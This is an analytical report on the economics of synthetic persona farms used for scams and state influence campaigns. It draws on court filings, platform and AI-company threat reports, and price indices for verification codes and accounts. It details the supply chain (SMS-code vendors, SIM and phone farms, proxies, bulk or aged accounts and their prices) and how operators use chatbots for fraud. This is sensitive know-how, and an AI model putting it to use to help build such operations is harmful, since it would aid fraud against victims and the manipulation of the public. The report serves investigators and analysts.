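# The economics of synthetic persona farms for fraud and influence

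## What a synthetic persona farm is

A synthetic persona is an invented online identity, made partly or wholly with artificial intelligence (AI) and presented as a real person. It has a name, pictures, a history and a way of talking. A persona farm is an organised operation that runs many such personas at once. Some farms use them to cheat people out of money, some to sway opinion for a government or another sponsor, and some sell their use to clients. Before AI was used for this work, offices full of people were running invented identities by hand in the early 2010s. A farm today is still a business, with suppliers, staff and managers who want performance figures.

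Outsiders seldom see a farm's accounts, so investigators and regulators usually have to work out its size, costs and revenue from court papers and from what platforms and AI companies publish after shutting it down. They first have to decide what to count.

### What counts as a persona

A persona consists of more than the text it posts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on risks to African democracies, borrows a framework that treats an AI-made identity as a combination of cues. The paper suggests that the right combination could let an outsider pass as a member of an ethnic, religious or regional group.

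Affiliates of the Russian state broadcaster RT created such bundles on the social network X with a software package called Meliorator. The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory written with Dutch and Canadian agencies, describes three types of account that the software produced. The first had a full profile, with photographs, a place of residence and political leanings, and did most of the posting. The second had little beyond a user name and was used to like others' posts. The third drew on data collected from websites, posted heavily, gathered followers and looked the most genuine.

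The FBI called all of these accounts bots. The near-empty account is a bot in the simple sense, because software repeats an action through it and it has no identity to examine. The other two are personas, because they still look like real people when a stranger clicks on the profile. This difference affects any count of personas. The Justice Department announced in July 2024 that it had searched 968 X accounts belonging to this operation, but not necessarily all of them were personas.

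A stolen account differs from a synthetic persona because a real person opened it. The criminal who takes it over also gets its friends and history, along with an owner who may complain. The distinction is less clear when farms buy accounts and pages second-hand, as they sometimes do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on users the company had banned, describes a Facebook page called "Kenya Watchtower" that was originally named "Farmtown5". Investigators inferred that a Russian-linked operation had acquired the page from an unrelated supplier. Although the page was second-hand, it belongs in a farm's inventory because its identity was new.

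Paid influencers are real people who take money to say things to an audience they already have. Farms sometimes court them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes fabricated American and Chinese-immigrant personas that encouraged a real influencer who was criticising the United States. An influencer's fee buys access to an existing audience, so an analyst should count it separately from the cost of building one.

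Synthetic identity fraud is the term most likely to mislead. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* gives the payments industry's definition, which is combining pieces of personal information, such as a name, a birth date and a Social Security number, to fabricate a person or entity for dishonest gain. Typical uses are hiding a bad credit history and borrowing with no intention of repaying. The fabricated person has to pass a lender's checks of its records, whereas a synthetic persona has to convince a person who reads its posts or messages and perhaps replies, and it can do so without a government number. The two overlap when a farm needs a bank or payment account, but loss figures for synthetic identity fraud are almost no guide to persona farms.

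Some researchers now write about AI swarms. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memory, coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt in real time, work across platforms and need minimal human oversight. The last condition is the hardest to meet. The farms that investigators have documented employ many people, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* expects mixed human and AI campaigns to be more likely than fully autonomous ones, because effective operations still depend on locally embedded networks.

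### The production chain

Every farm has to obtain accounts, keep them running, write and converse through them, reach an audience, and then either collect money or report to a client.

Obtaining accounts usually begins with a phone number. Many platforms text a one-time code to a number before they open an account, a check known as SMS verification, and there is now a resale market for these codes. Some of the codes come from SIM farms, which are banks of devices that hold many SIM cards and receive codes or send messages in bulk. Farms also use email addresses to register accounts. Meliorator's operators did this through mail servers on two internet domains they controlled, and the FBI seized both domains.

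An input like this is a choke point if few suppliers provide it, operators cannot easily replace it, and losing it substantially raises costs or cuts returns. Two domain names probably don't qualify, since anyone can register more, but phone numbers are a better candidate.

Operators then have to maintain the accounts. Phone farms, which are racks of real or cloud-hosted phones, let a small staff control many accounts per device. Residential proxies route traffic through household internet connections so it appears to come from ordinary users. A takedown is the removal of accounts or infrastructure by a platform, an AI company or the police. Account life is the time between an account's creation and its removal or abandonment, and it can be very short. In internal reports seen by OpenAI, a Chinese operator recorded that platforms had taken down almost 200 of one campaign's accounts in the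 first few days. Operators who lose accounts often move to another supplier, platform, country or method, which is called displacement.

Writing posts and holding conversations have different economics. An operator can write a post once and leave it, while a conversation needs prompt replies. Meliorator could reply to direct messages, but the FBI found that it generally avoided them to limit the need for real-time responses. An influence operation can work without these conversations, whereas a romance scam relies on them to get money. Many farms now use a human-machine team, in which a model drafts messages and a person selects, edits or approves them.

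Cheap text helps a persona farm least in reaching an audience. OpenAI matched six posts on X to a single batch that a user with links to Rybar, a Russian media network, had generated from one prompt. The most viewed post, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, drew over 150,000 views, while the least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, drew 57. The sample is small, but the posts had the same origin and similar quality, so the accounts' existing audiences are the obvious explanation for the difference. Farms without followers can buy attention through advertising.

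At the end of the chain the two kinds of farm part company.

### Fraud is paid by victims, influence by a sponsor

OpenAI described a fraud operation, which it named "Date Bait", run by a network very likely based in Cambodia. The network bought social media advertisements for a fake dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to the messaging app Telegram with a tracking link and a promotional code. There, they received both automated replies and messages from staff using ChatGPT. A "mentor" then pressed each man to complete "tasks", each requiring a larger payment than the last. OpenAI calls the stages of such schemes the ping (first contact), the zing (strong emotion) and the sting (taking the money).

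Apart from the fraud, the operation was organized like an ordinary sales business, with departments called Lead Generation, Reception Team and Supervisor Team. In daily reports, staff estimated the value of the final extraction from each target, which they called the "kill". Because the revenue came from victims, the owners could judge the operation by its profit, which was the money taken minus the cost of finding and working the victims.

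Outsiders have more difficulty verifying an operation's scale and income. The scammers' messages suggested that they worked hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Published figures can also be wrong. OpenAI reproduced a letter demanding 20.5 million rupiah from one victim and converted the sum to $12,000, but it was worth about $1,200 at the time.

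A fraud farm also doesn't stick to one scheme. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a single Cambodian network that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and also impersonated the police. An estimate based only on romance-scam complaints would miss much of its income. The network likely operated in or around Poipet, a city that press and other public reports have linked to scam compounds, which are guarded sites where gangs run online fraud, often with trafficked workers.

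Influence farms get their money from sponsors who want to influence other people. The Justice Department (2024) alleged that three Russian organisations behind the Doppelganger campaign, including the company Social Design Agency, worked under the direction and control of the Russian Presidential Administration. A sponsor of this kind has to rely on reports from the people it is paying, because it cannot tell from a bank balance whether the campaign worked.

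This favours whatever is easy to count. In a campaign defending a Russian accused of leading a cult in Argentina, the instructions that OpenAI saw required 20 posts a day from each fake account, along with daily progress updates. The campaign's typical Facebook posts drew single-digit engagement. The Chinese operator's reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" recorded more than 50,000 posts by one unit across over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, under 0.3 per cent, got more than 300 shares or comments.

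A fraud farm with a response rate like that would need very lucrative victims to survive, but a sponsored farm can continue as long as its sponsor is satisfied. Weak engagement doesn't prove the money was wasted, though. The same reports claimed that harassment had driven some dissidents to post less or give up, an effect that a count of shares wouldn't measure.

### From the troll farm to the AI-assisted farm

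The best-documented early farm is the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company registered in July 2013. The main source is the Justice Department's February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, whose contents are allegations. The accompanying press release, *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, states that the indictment does not allege that the conduct altered the 2016 election result.

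Prosecutors described an organisation of hundreds of people under a management group, with departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, information technology and finance. A unit sometimes called the "translator project" focused on the United States and had more than 80 employees by July 2016. Its "specialists" worked day and night shifts to match American time zones and consulted lists of American holidays. Managers reviewed posts for authenticity and advised staff on how many accounts to operate and what each was for. A main account published posts, and auxiliary accounts promoted it through links and reposts. Staff also used the stolen identities of real Americans to open bank and PayPal accounts, so the operation combined an influence farm with the kind of false identity used in bank fraud.

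The money came from Concord, a group of companies controlled by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. In September 2016 the monthly budget submitted to Concord exceeded 73 million roubles, or $1.25 million. That budget covered all of Project Lakhta, including work aimed at audiences inside Russia and in other countries, though people often quote it as the price of interfering in the American election. It therefore can't be divided by the 80 people on the American desk, which would give more than $15,000 a month each, to find what the desk cost per person.

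*United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova* (2018), the Justice Department's complaint against the project's chief accountant, puts actual spending at about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017. The proposed budget for the first half of 2018 was more than 650 million roubles. About 5.2 million of that, or 0.8 per cent, was for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, together with "bloggers" and "developing accounts" on Twitter.

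The agency had a little income of its own. It typically charged American merchants and websites $25 to $50 for a promotional post on its popular pages. This income was small compared with the sponsor's funds. At $50 each, the agency would have needed 25,000 posts to cover its costs for September 2016.

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (January 2023), Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues expected language models, the software behind chatbots, to make text cheaper to produce, which would attract more propagandists and give firms for hire an advantage. Campaigns would no longer need the copy-and-pasted wording that had given many of them away, and one-to-one chatbots might become practical.

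In the recorded cases, operators first used AI to create personas and write their text. RT's affiliates had access to Meliorator as early as 2022, and used AI for the profile photographs. Operators later used AI for translation and short comments. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Cambodian romance-scam network that used ChatGPT for both. By 2026, the Date Bait chatbot was handling first contact, though people still handled the later stages, when victims paid. By then, the operators of the personas that courted the influencer had also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins, and scam managers were using it for staff paperwork. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, described the pattern in October 2025 as "new tools to do the same old job", according to Scripps News.

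This record is biased toward what AI companies can see, which is what people type into their models. They don't see farms buying phone numbers, and they may see nothing of a farm that runs a downloadable model on its own machines, as the Chinese operator claimed to do. The evidence that farms first used AI for writing is therefore stronger than any evidence that they don't use it for other tasks.

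### The quantities to estimate

Assessing a farm requires six numbers. The first is how many accounts are live on a given date. Takedown announcements usually give a total accumulated over months, which can be far larger.

An account's cost and lifespan only make sense together. A $1 account that lasts ten days costs ten cents a day, while a $4 account that lasts eighty days costs five.

Accounts per operator, the number of live personas one worker runs, is the main measure of labour productivity. It is easy to inflate by counting near-empty auxiliary accounts as full personas. Cost per message is the total spent on wages, AI fees and account upkeep divided by the number of messages the farm sends. A reply in a month-long romance will cost more than a reposted slogan.

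Return per account is the hardest of the six. For an influence farm, return has no natural unit, and dividing the sponsor's budget by the number of accounts gives a cost, even if the farm's managers call it a return. For fraud the unit is money, but several personas may share a victim. In Date Bait, a receptionist made the introduction and a mentor took the payments, so crediting the whole sum to the mentor's account would leave the receptionist's with no return. Return per victim, or per worker, is often the safer figure.

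## Estimating the size of an operation from public records

Public records rarely give the number of accounts a farm has live on a given date. Analysts usually have to work from figures in a court filing about one site, a platform's total for a quarter, an AI company's report on a few banned users, or something one criminal told another.

### What each kind of record can show

Court filings tend to have the best detail, since prosecutors can seize documents and devices that nobody else sees. But prosecutors pick the documents that help them prove a crime, and they have no reason to describe an average site. The reliability of a quoted document also depends on who wrote it. A payroll ledger is fairly trustworthy, because somebody complains if it is wrong, but a contractor's progress report to his boss is less so.

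Operators have reasons to exaggerate. Staff at some farms send daily figures to managers who judge them on those figures, and executives like to impress each other.

AI companies see only how their own models are used, but they are good sources on how a farm divides its work. The number of users they ban is almost useless for estimating how many accounts a farm runs, because the farm can use one login to write for hundreds of personas.

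A company's findings also depend on its tools. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) breaks down about a month of prompts to the Meta AI assistant that a classifier for cyber misuse had flagged. Nearly 92 per cent involved developing exploits (programs for breaking into systems), and under 5 per cent involved social engineering (tricking people). Yet in the same report, Meta's fraud investigators describe scammers using AI at every stage of an operation. The gap is probably because the classifier looks for hacking, which a request for a friendly message to a stranger doesn't resemble. Meta cautions that its observations depend on where and how it looks.

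Platforms are the outsiders best placed to count a farm's live accounts, because they can see the accounts and often the devices behind them. However, they mostly publish the number of accounts they have removed.

### Prince Group's phone farms

The US Department of Justice's indictment in *United States of America v. Chen Zhi* (October 2025) gives the fullest public description of a large farm's equipment. It charges the chairman of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors allege that the group built and ran at least ten scam compounds in Cambodia. None of this is proven. The department's accompanying press release, *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*, states that an indictment is merely an allegation.

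According to the indictment, Chen kept documents describing the completion of two phone farm facilities with 1,250 phones, which controlled 76,000 accounts on a popular social media platform. That is about 61 accounts per phone.

The 1,250 phones are the total for both facilities, but VietNamNet, a Vietnamese news site, reported 1,250 at each. That would mean 2,500 phones controlled the 76,000 accounts, or about 30 accounts per phone. Anyone who used that ratio to estimate another site's accounts from its phones would get half as many as the correct ratio gives. The press release is vaguer than the indictment, with "thousands of phones" and "hundreds of workers". The indictment mentions thousands of trafficked migrants, but in a sentence about the scam industry in Cambodia and elsewhere, so the figure isn't a headcount for Prince Group.

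If a phone with 61 accounts shows one at a time and runs all day, each account gets less than 24 minutes. That is enough to send opening messages or keep a profile looking active, but not to sustain a romance on every account. The documents also marked the facilities' completion, perhaps before the platform had removed many accounts. The 76,000 figure is therefore better read as the number of accounts the facilities could control when they opened than as the number of personas talking to victims. The indictment doesn't give the date of the documents, the name of the platform or the number of people who worked there.

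A ledger that Chen had saved helps with a different part of the estimate by showing which fraud schemes were assigned to which buildings and floors at Jinhong Park, one of the compounds. The excerpt that prosecutors reproduced has 16 entries across three buildings. Eight are for *jingliao*, or scripted chat, aimed variously at European and American, Chinese, Taiwanese and Vietnamese targets. The others include "order fraud", loans and stocks.

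An analyst can get a minimum number of teams and a rough idea of their work from this, but not a headcount. The type of work matters because a team that chats with victims for weeks needs fewer, better accounts than one that sends everybody the same offer. The indictment also mentions payroll ledgers for the group's online gambling business from about 2018 to 2024. Similar records for the scam floors would show how many people worked there, if prosecutors have them and produce them at trial.

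The indictment also suggests that the group both made accounts and bought access to existing ones. Internal guidance included instructions to register accounts in bulk and to use photographs of women who were not "too beautiful", so that the profiles would look genuine. In about 2018, an executive helped to obtain millions of mobile numbers and account passwords from an illicit online marketplace.

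The millions of numbers do not imply millions of accounts. Even two million numbers, the least that "millions" can mean, would be about 26 for each of the 76,000 accounts. The extra numbers could have been used to replace accounts that stopped working or to supply other compounds, and some may have belonged to people the operation meant to contact. Similarly, the 49 million accounts in the SIMCARTEL case, which concerned a European SIM-farm service, are the total opened over time, not the number live at once.

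### Testing the $30 million a day

The indictment also includes a claim that Prince Group was earning over $30 million a day in 2018. It came from an executive whom prosecutors call Co-Conspirator-2, who chaired a Prince Group subsidiary from 2017 to 2022 and allegedly managed the group's corrupt dealings with police. He was in a position to know, but he made the claim about four years later, in the summer of 2022, and prosecutors describe it as a boast.

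His claim also covers more than persona fraud. It refers to "pig-butchering", in which a scammer builds a relationship before proposing a fake investment, and to "related illicit activities", which could include the online gambling that the group also ran.

The group's boast of $30 million a day, which would have come to about $11 billion over the year, can't be converted into a return per account without knowing how many accounts the whole group had. The 76,000 accounts belong to two facilities and a single platform, and may date from another year. Dividing the group's total by that number gives roughly $395 per account per day, or $144,000 a year, which is hard to believe of accounts that get a few minutes of phone time each day. If the group had ten times as many accounts, the figure would fall to about $39 a day.

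The total is easier to test. Americans reported $5.8 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2024, according to an FBI figure in the US Department of Justice's press release. If the boast were true, one company took in nearly twice that amount six years earlier. Many victims never report their losses, and Prince Group's victims were all over the world, so the comparison makes the claim doubtful but doesn't rule it out.

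The US Department of Justice alleges that a network in Brooklyn moved more than $18 million for Prince Group from over 250 victims between about May 2021 and August 2022. This is around $72,000 per victim and $37,000 a day. To reach $30 million a day, Prince Group would have needed some 800 such networks, or more than 400 new victims every day at the same average loss. The Brooklyn network served scammers at one compound and elsewhere, and handled only American victims, so its takings are a minimum for Prince Group's total.

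Chen's bitcoin offers a third check on the boasted income. Prosecutors allege that Chen had amassed about 127,271 coins by around 2020. They were worth about $15 billion when the US government announced in October 2025 that it held them, but most of that value came from the later rise in the price. Bitcoin traded at around $10,000 for much of 2020, so the coins would have been worth about $1.3 billion then, or six weeks of the boasted income. The group could have earned more than this, since Chen may have had other savings, and the group had costs and allegedly spent heavily on bribes and luxuries. Even so, all three checks suggest that the boast was too high, and an analyst should treat $30 million a day as a loose upper limit for the whole group.

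### What platform totals count

Platforms report far larger numbers. Meta (2026) told a House of Commons committee in May that it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025. The quarterly figure had been as high as 1.4 billion a year earlier and as low as 687 million in the second quarter of 2025. Meta updates the series every six months, and the 2026 edition of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers the first half of 2026.

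These totals mostly count failed attempts. In *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?*, Schultz (2019), then the company's head of analytics, explained that Facebook dealt with fake accounts at three points. It blocked some before they were created, for instance by refusing all traffic from certain internet addresses. It removed others at sign-up, usually within minutes. It removed the rest later, when they began to behave suspiciously or users reported them.

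| Stage | In the removals total? | In the prevalence estimate? | Could it have reached people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked before creation | No | No | No |
| Removed at sign-up | Yes | No | Hardly ever |
| Removed later | Yes | Yes, if it was active | Yes |
| Active and not yet removed | No | Yes | Yes |

A single clumsy attacker can therefore distort the removals total for a whole quarter. In Schultz's example, a spammer creates a million accounts from one internet address and Facebook removes them all at once, which adds a million to the total even though nobody saw the accounts. The current definition in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* still leaves out blocked attempts to create accounts. It does include profiles that people have made for a business or a pet, which break the rules but have nothing to do with fraud.

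Meta also told the committee that it had found 99.9 per cent of the removed accounts before anyone reported them. This percentage covers only the accounts Meta caught, so it doesn't measure how many Meta missed.

Prevalence, the estimated share of active accounts that are fake, is closer to what an analyst wants than the number of removals. Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report to the European Union puts it at about 4 per cent of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5 per cent in the fourth. Removals rose by 59 per cent between the two quarters, from 692 million to 1.1 billion.

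It is now harder to convert the 5 per cent into a number of accounts. Meta no longer publishes Facebook's monthly user count, according to PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds*. It still publishes the number of people who use any of its apps each day, which Meta (2026) put at 3.6 billion for June 2026. Five per cent of that is 180 million. The figure for Facebook alone should be lower, because it has fewer users than all the apps together, and it would still include accounts made for pets. The 1.1 billion accounts removed in one quarter are more than six times the upper limit of 180 million.

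Neither statistic gives the size of any particular farm. The six influence networks in Meta's report for the first half of 2026 had about 1,450 Facebook accounts in total. The removals for one quarter outnumber these accounts by more than 700,000 to one, so an influence campaign could double in size without changing the total Meta publishes.

Narrower totals have problems too. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) reported that the company disrupted nearly 12 million accounts linked to criminal scam centres across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in the first half of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gave 10.9 million for all of 2025, but that figure covers centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and Meta didn't list the apps it included. Subtracting the first figure from the second to estimate removals in the second half of the year would give a negative number.

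### Accounts that reached someone

A farm may have many accounts that survive sign-up but never connect with real users. Facebook's *Detecting fake accounts on social networks with SybilEdge* (2020), which introduces a method for detecting new fake accounts, explains that attackers must create accounts and then connect them to real users before they can do much harm.

Meta found an extreme case in Pakistan, where somebody had mass-produced about 575,000 Facebook accounts and left most of them dormant. Software had apparently generated the names, some of which were unpronounceable strings of Hindi letters. Meta believes the makers were letting the accounts age so that they would look more legitimate when used, and Meta removed them before they could engage with anyone. The operation therefore had a huge number of accounts but almost no reach. Meta thinks one group probably made the accounts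 for others to use, though it can't rule out a single operator.

Small networks can reach many people. An Iranian network posing as American students and activists had 35 accounts, but about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of them, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026). By comparison, a Russian network of 21 accounts and pages that Meta linked to the Social Design Agency had about 1,300 followers.

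Follower counts are only a rough measure of reach. They can overstate it, because some followers may be fake and many won't see a given post. They can also understate it. About 5,000 Instagram accounts, run mainly from Uganda, posed as animal rescues and other charities and spread through distressing videos that people shared without following anyone. Advertising activity is also a rough measure of reach. Meta reports that it blocks Doppelganger's advertisements, typically before anyone sees them, but it has an interest in saying so and outsiders can't easily check.

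An analyst should keep separate figures for accounts that somebody tried to open, accounts that existed, accounts that were live on a given date, and accounts that reached real people.

### Giving a range

The best starting point for estimating the size of a single farm is usually its equipment, because the number of phones is harder to exaggerate than the number of accounts. Suppose photographs and an evidence list from a raid show 400 working phones.

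The next step is to estimate the number of accounts on each phone. If investigators can open a random sample of the phones, they should count the accounts and use the average. Otherwise, they can start from Prince Group's figure of 61, but it comes from one operator's documents and needs a wide margin. Other farms may have many more accounts per phone. Meta found a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages, centred on Nigeria, in which a small number of devices were connected to a disproportionately large number of accounts. At 30 to 90 accounts per phone, the 400 phones would have controlled 12,000 to 36,000 accounts.

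Many of these accounts will be dead. If the raid produced a list of user names, the analyst can draw 100 at random and check how many were still open just before the raid. If 40 were, the true share is probably between 30 and 50 per cent, which lowers the estimate to between 3,600 and 18,000 live accounts. This range is wide because it multiplies all the low guesses together and all the high guesses together, but there is too little evidence about accounts per phone to justify a narrower one.

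The average lifespan of an account gives a separate check on the estimate. If a farm's size is steady, its number of live accounts equals the number it opens each day multiplied by the average lifespan in days. If purchase records show 200 new accounts a day and accounts last 30 days on average, the farm has about 6,000 live accounts, which is well inside the range.

The analyst should then check whether the staff could have run the estimated number of accounts. With 60 workers, an estimate of about 3,600 to 18,000 live accounts implies 60 to 300 per worker. Nobody can hold hundreds of long conversations at once, so if the operation is a romance-scam farm, most of the accounts must be idle, automated or used only for first contact. An influence farm that posts through software could run even 300 accounts per worker.

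The number of posts helps to separate accounts in use from accounts in reserve. If the farm in the example sets the same quota as the campaign in Argentina, 20 posts a day per account, and its logs contain 80,000 posts a day, about 4,000 accounts are posting. The number is higher if workers are missing their quota.

The analyst could then report 3,600 to 18,000 live accounts, most likely towards the lower end, with about 4,000 posting each day. The estimate needs a date and a list of the platforms it covers. It is an estimate of accounts, not personas, since one persona may have profiles on several sites. An operation aimed at Armenia's 2026 election, which Meta attributed to the Russian organisation ANO Dialog, was on TikTok and YouTube as well as Meta's platforms. If each persona in the example had three accounts, the farm would have 1,200 to 6,000 personas.

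## Pricing the accounts, phone numbers and devices

The farm in the last example had 400 phones and about 6,000 live accounts, and it opened 200 new accounts a day. To estimate its costs, an analyst needs prices for phone numbers or finished accounts, and for devices, internet connections and pictures. Sellers advertise most of these openly, so prices are easier to find than almost anything else about a farm.

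### Verification codes

The best price data is for SMS verification. Researchers at the University of Cambridge run the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what vendors charge for a verification code on more than 500 platforms in nearly every country. Their analysis of a year of prices appeared in *Science* in December 2025. The university's announcement, *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, says the team found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. The index uses prices from four vendors at a time, and the team keeps others in reserve.

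The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index uses a script to collect each vendor's price and stock for every combination of country and platform. According to its *Methodology*, the average gives more weight to vendors with more codes available. The index therefore measures asking prices, and a vendor with a large unsold stock counts for more than one that sells out. The methodology lists five vendors where the study used four, so anyone comparing prices over several years should check that the vendors are the same.

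The table gives averages for the year to July 2025. The figure for Turkey comes from The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025).

| Country (all platforms) | Price per code | Platform (all countries) | Price per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| Turkey | $2.54 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
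| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

The average price for a country or platform can be a poor guide to the price of a particular code. The Jerusalem Post reported in December 2025 that an American number for WhatsApp cost about $3, more than ten times the American average, while one for X cost 8 cents. *'Verifying' fake accounts via SMS cheaper than your coffee* (2025), reposted on the blog Malaysians Must Know the Truth, gives prices for Malaysian numbers on 23 December 2025. They averaged 40 cents but ranged from 1 cent for the chat service Discord to 80 cents for the delivery app Lalamove. Vendors stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025 after a change in Russian law, so the Russian price is already out of date.

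The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. The cost of the card probably isn't the whole explanation, because even a $30 card would add only 30 cents to each code if the vendor sold 100 codes from it. A price near $5 suggests that vendors sell few codes from each Japanese card, or that identity checks keep cards scarce.

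Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's leaders, gives two reasons for the price of WhatsApp and Telegram accounts. Both apps tie an account to a visible phone number, so anyone posing as a local needs a local number. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered. WhatsApp may also vet new accounts more strictly. The company told The Jerusalem Post that it looks at technical and behavioural signals as well as the number. The index can't separate these explanations, because demand for local numbers and strict vetting would both raise the price.

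A cheap code may also not work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large provider and over 90 per cent with another. They attributed much of the difference to whether the numbers were virtual or came from physical SIM cards, because many platforms now block virtual numbers. If a buyer pays 26 cents per attempt, including failures, a working account costs $1.24 from the first provider and 29 cents from the second. Multiplying the number of accounts by the advertised price could therefore understate the cost by a factor of nearly five.

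### Prices before elections

The Cambridge team compared prices for eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections, held between the summers of 2024 and 2025. Prices rose by an average of 12 per cent for Telegram codes and 15 per cent for WhatsApp codes. Prices for the other six platforms, which included Facebook, X and TikTok, did not move with the elections.

The researchers suspect that influence operations were buying local numbers. Testing eight platforms makes a chance result more likely, but the two where prices rose are the two where users can see the number, as the researchers' explanation predicts. The data don't identify the buyers. Parties, marketing firms and fraudsters may all want more local accounts during a campaign, and one vendor told The Jerusalem Post that its customers included software testers, marketers and people protecting their personal data. Prices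 might also rise before demand does, if vendors expect a rush, or without extra demand, if apps tighten their checks before a vote.

To attribute the rise to influence operations, investigators would have to connect phone numbers sold in those weeks to accounts that then spread propaganda. Operators may also have been preparing accounts on Facebook, even though prices there stayed flat. They can use accounts registered in any country, so demand from one country's election would barely affect prices in a world market. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, also notes that state operations often have their own infrastructure, and purchases made elsewhere can't affect these vendors' prices.

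The 15 per cent rise adds about 15 cents to the $1.02 price of a WhatsApp account, so 10,000 accounts would cost about $1,500 more. Investigators might find the rise useful as a warning, but it wouldn't deter a government.

### How a SIM farm makes money from ten-cent codes

A code can sell for less than a SIM card costs because the vendor sells many codes for the same phone number. Dek describes vendors recovering the cost of a card from popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profiting from many less popular platforms. If a card costs $4, one WhatsApp code and one Telegram code at the average prices bring in $1.91, and 21 more codes at 10 cents each cover the rest, after which nearly all revenue is profit.

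On 10 October 2025, in the SIMCARTEL case, police in Latvia shut down a service that rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries. The State Police of Latvia's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās* lists 40,000 seized SIM cards and 1,200 seized SIM boxes, devices that connect many cards to the phone network. That is about 33 cards per box. Europol, the European Union's police agency, traced over 49 million accounts to the service, according to CyberScoop's *Europol dismantles cybercrime network linked to $5.8M in financial losses*.

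The 49 million accounts work out to 1,225 per active card. The Latvian police say that customers could register with more than 160 online services. If each card opened one account on each of 160 services, 49 million accounts would require about 306,000 cards, nearly eight times the number that were active when police arrived. The farm must therefore have reused each number across platforms and kept replacing its cards. CyberScoop reports that officers also seized hundreds of thousands of other SIM cards, which is consistent with the farm replacing its cards.

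The estimate of 306,000 cards could be too high, because some services may let a second account use the same number later. It is more likely to be too low, because few cards would have produced a sale for all 160 services. If each card averaged 40 sales, the farm would have used more than 1.2 million cards.

This ratio of 1,225 accounts per SIM card doesn't transfer to other farms. In September 2025 the US Secret Service disrupted a network around New York with more than 100,000 SIM cards. Using the ratio to estimate that the network had over 120 million accounts would be meaningless unless we knew how long the cards had been in use and whether anyone had used them to open accounts.

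At 10 cents a code, 49 million accounts would have brought in about $4.9 million over the service's life. Investigators have linked the service to fraud losses of nearly €5 million in Austria and Latvia, or about 10 euro cents per account. Fraudsters wouldn't keep buying numbers just to break even, so the known victims are probably a small fraction of the total, and many accounts may have served other purposes. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) describes customers using the numbers for fake shops, investment fraud and WhatsApp messages from supposed sons and daughters in trouble.

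### Finished accounts

A farm can buy existing accounts instead of registering new ones. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) averaged prices across three markets for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. In 2025, an Instagram account cost 0.8 euro cents on average and an X account 1.3 cents. YouTube, TikTok and Facebook accounts cost between 6 and 9 cents, Bluesky accounts 11.6 cents, and accounts on the Russian network VKontakte 71.5 cents.

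An Instagram account priced at 0.8 cents costs less than a tenth as much as the average Instagram verification code. The sellers may have opened those accounts with the cheapest phone numbers or with only an email address, and some of the accounts may be left over from earlier use. An analyst who knows that a farm bought its accounts in bulk shouldn't add the cost of verification codes to the price of the accounts.

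Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret high prices partly as a sign of strong platform defences, but their own tests only partly support this. Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended automatically created accounts, and accounts there were relatively expensive. But X and Instagram resisted automation more than TikTok and YouTube did, mainly with CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop software), and their accounts were much cheaper. CAPTCHAs add little to the price of an account because paying people to solve them can cost as little as $1 to $3 per thousand, according to *ProCAPTCHA*, a paper on password security.

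Accounts with a history cost far more. *FunFoneFarm and the Off-the-Shelf Scam Economy*, a July 2026 investigation by Elizen, Santos and Sell for HUMAN Security, which sells fraud-detection software, gives $20 as the price of an aged account on the dark web. Sellers leave such accounts open and build up ordinary activity on them before selling them. In *How much does a TikTok account cost?*, Mantzarlis (2026) found more than 2,000 TikTok accounts on offer in a single WhatsApp group over five months, at prices from 95 cents to $235. Most sellers promised that the accounts were ready to earn money through TikTok's own programmes, which makes them attractive to people with no interest in fraud or politics.

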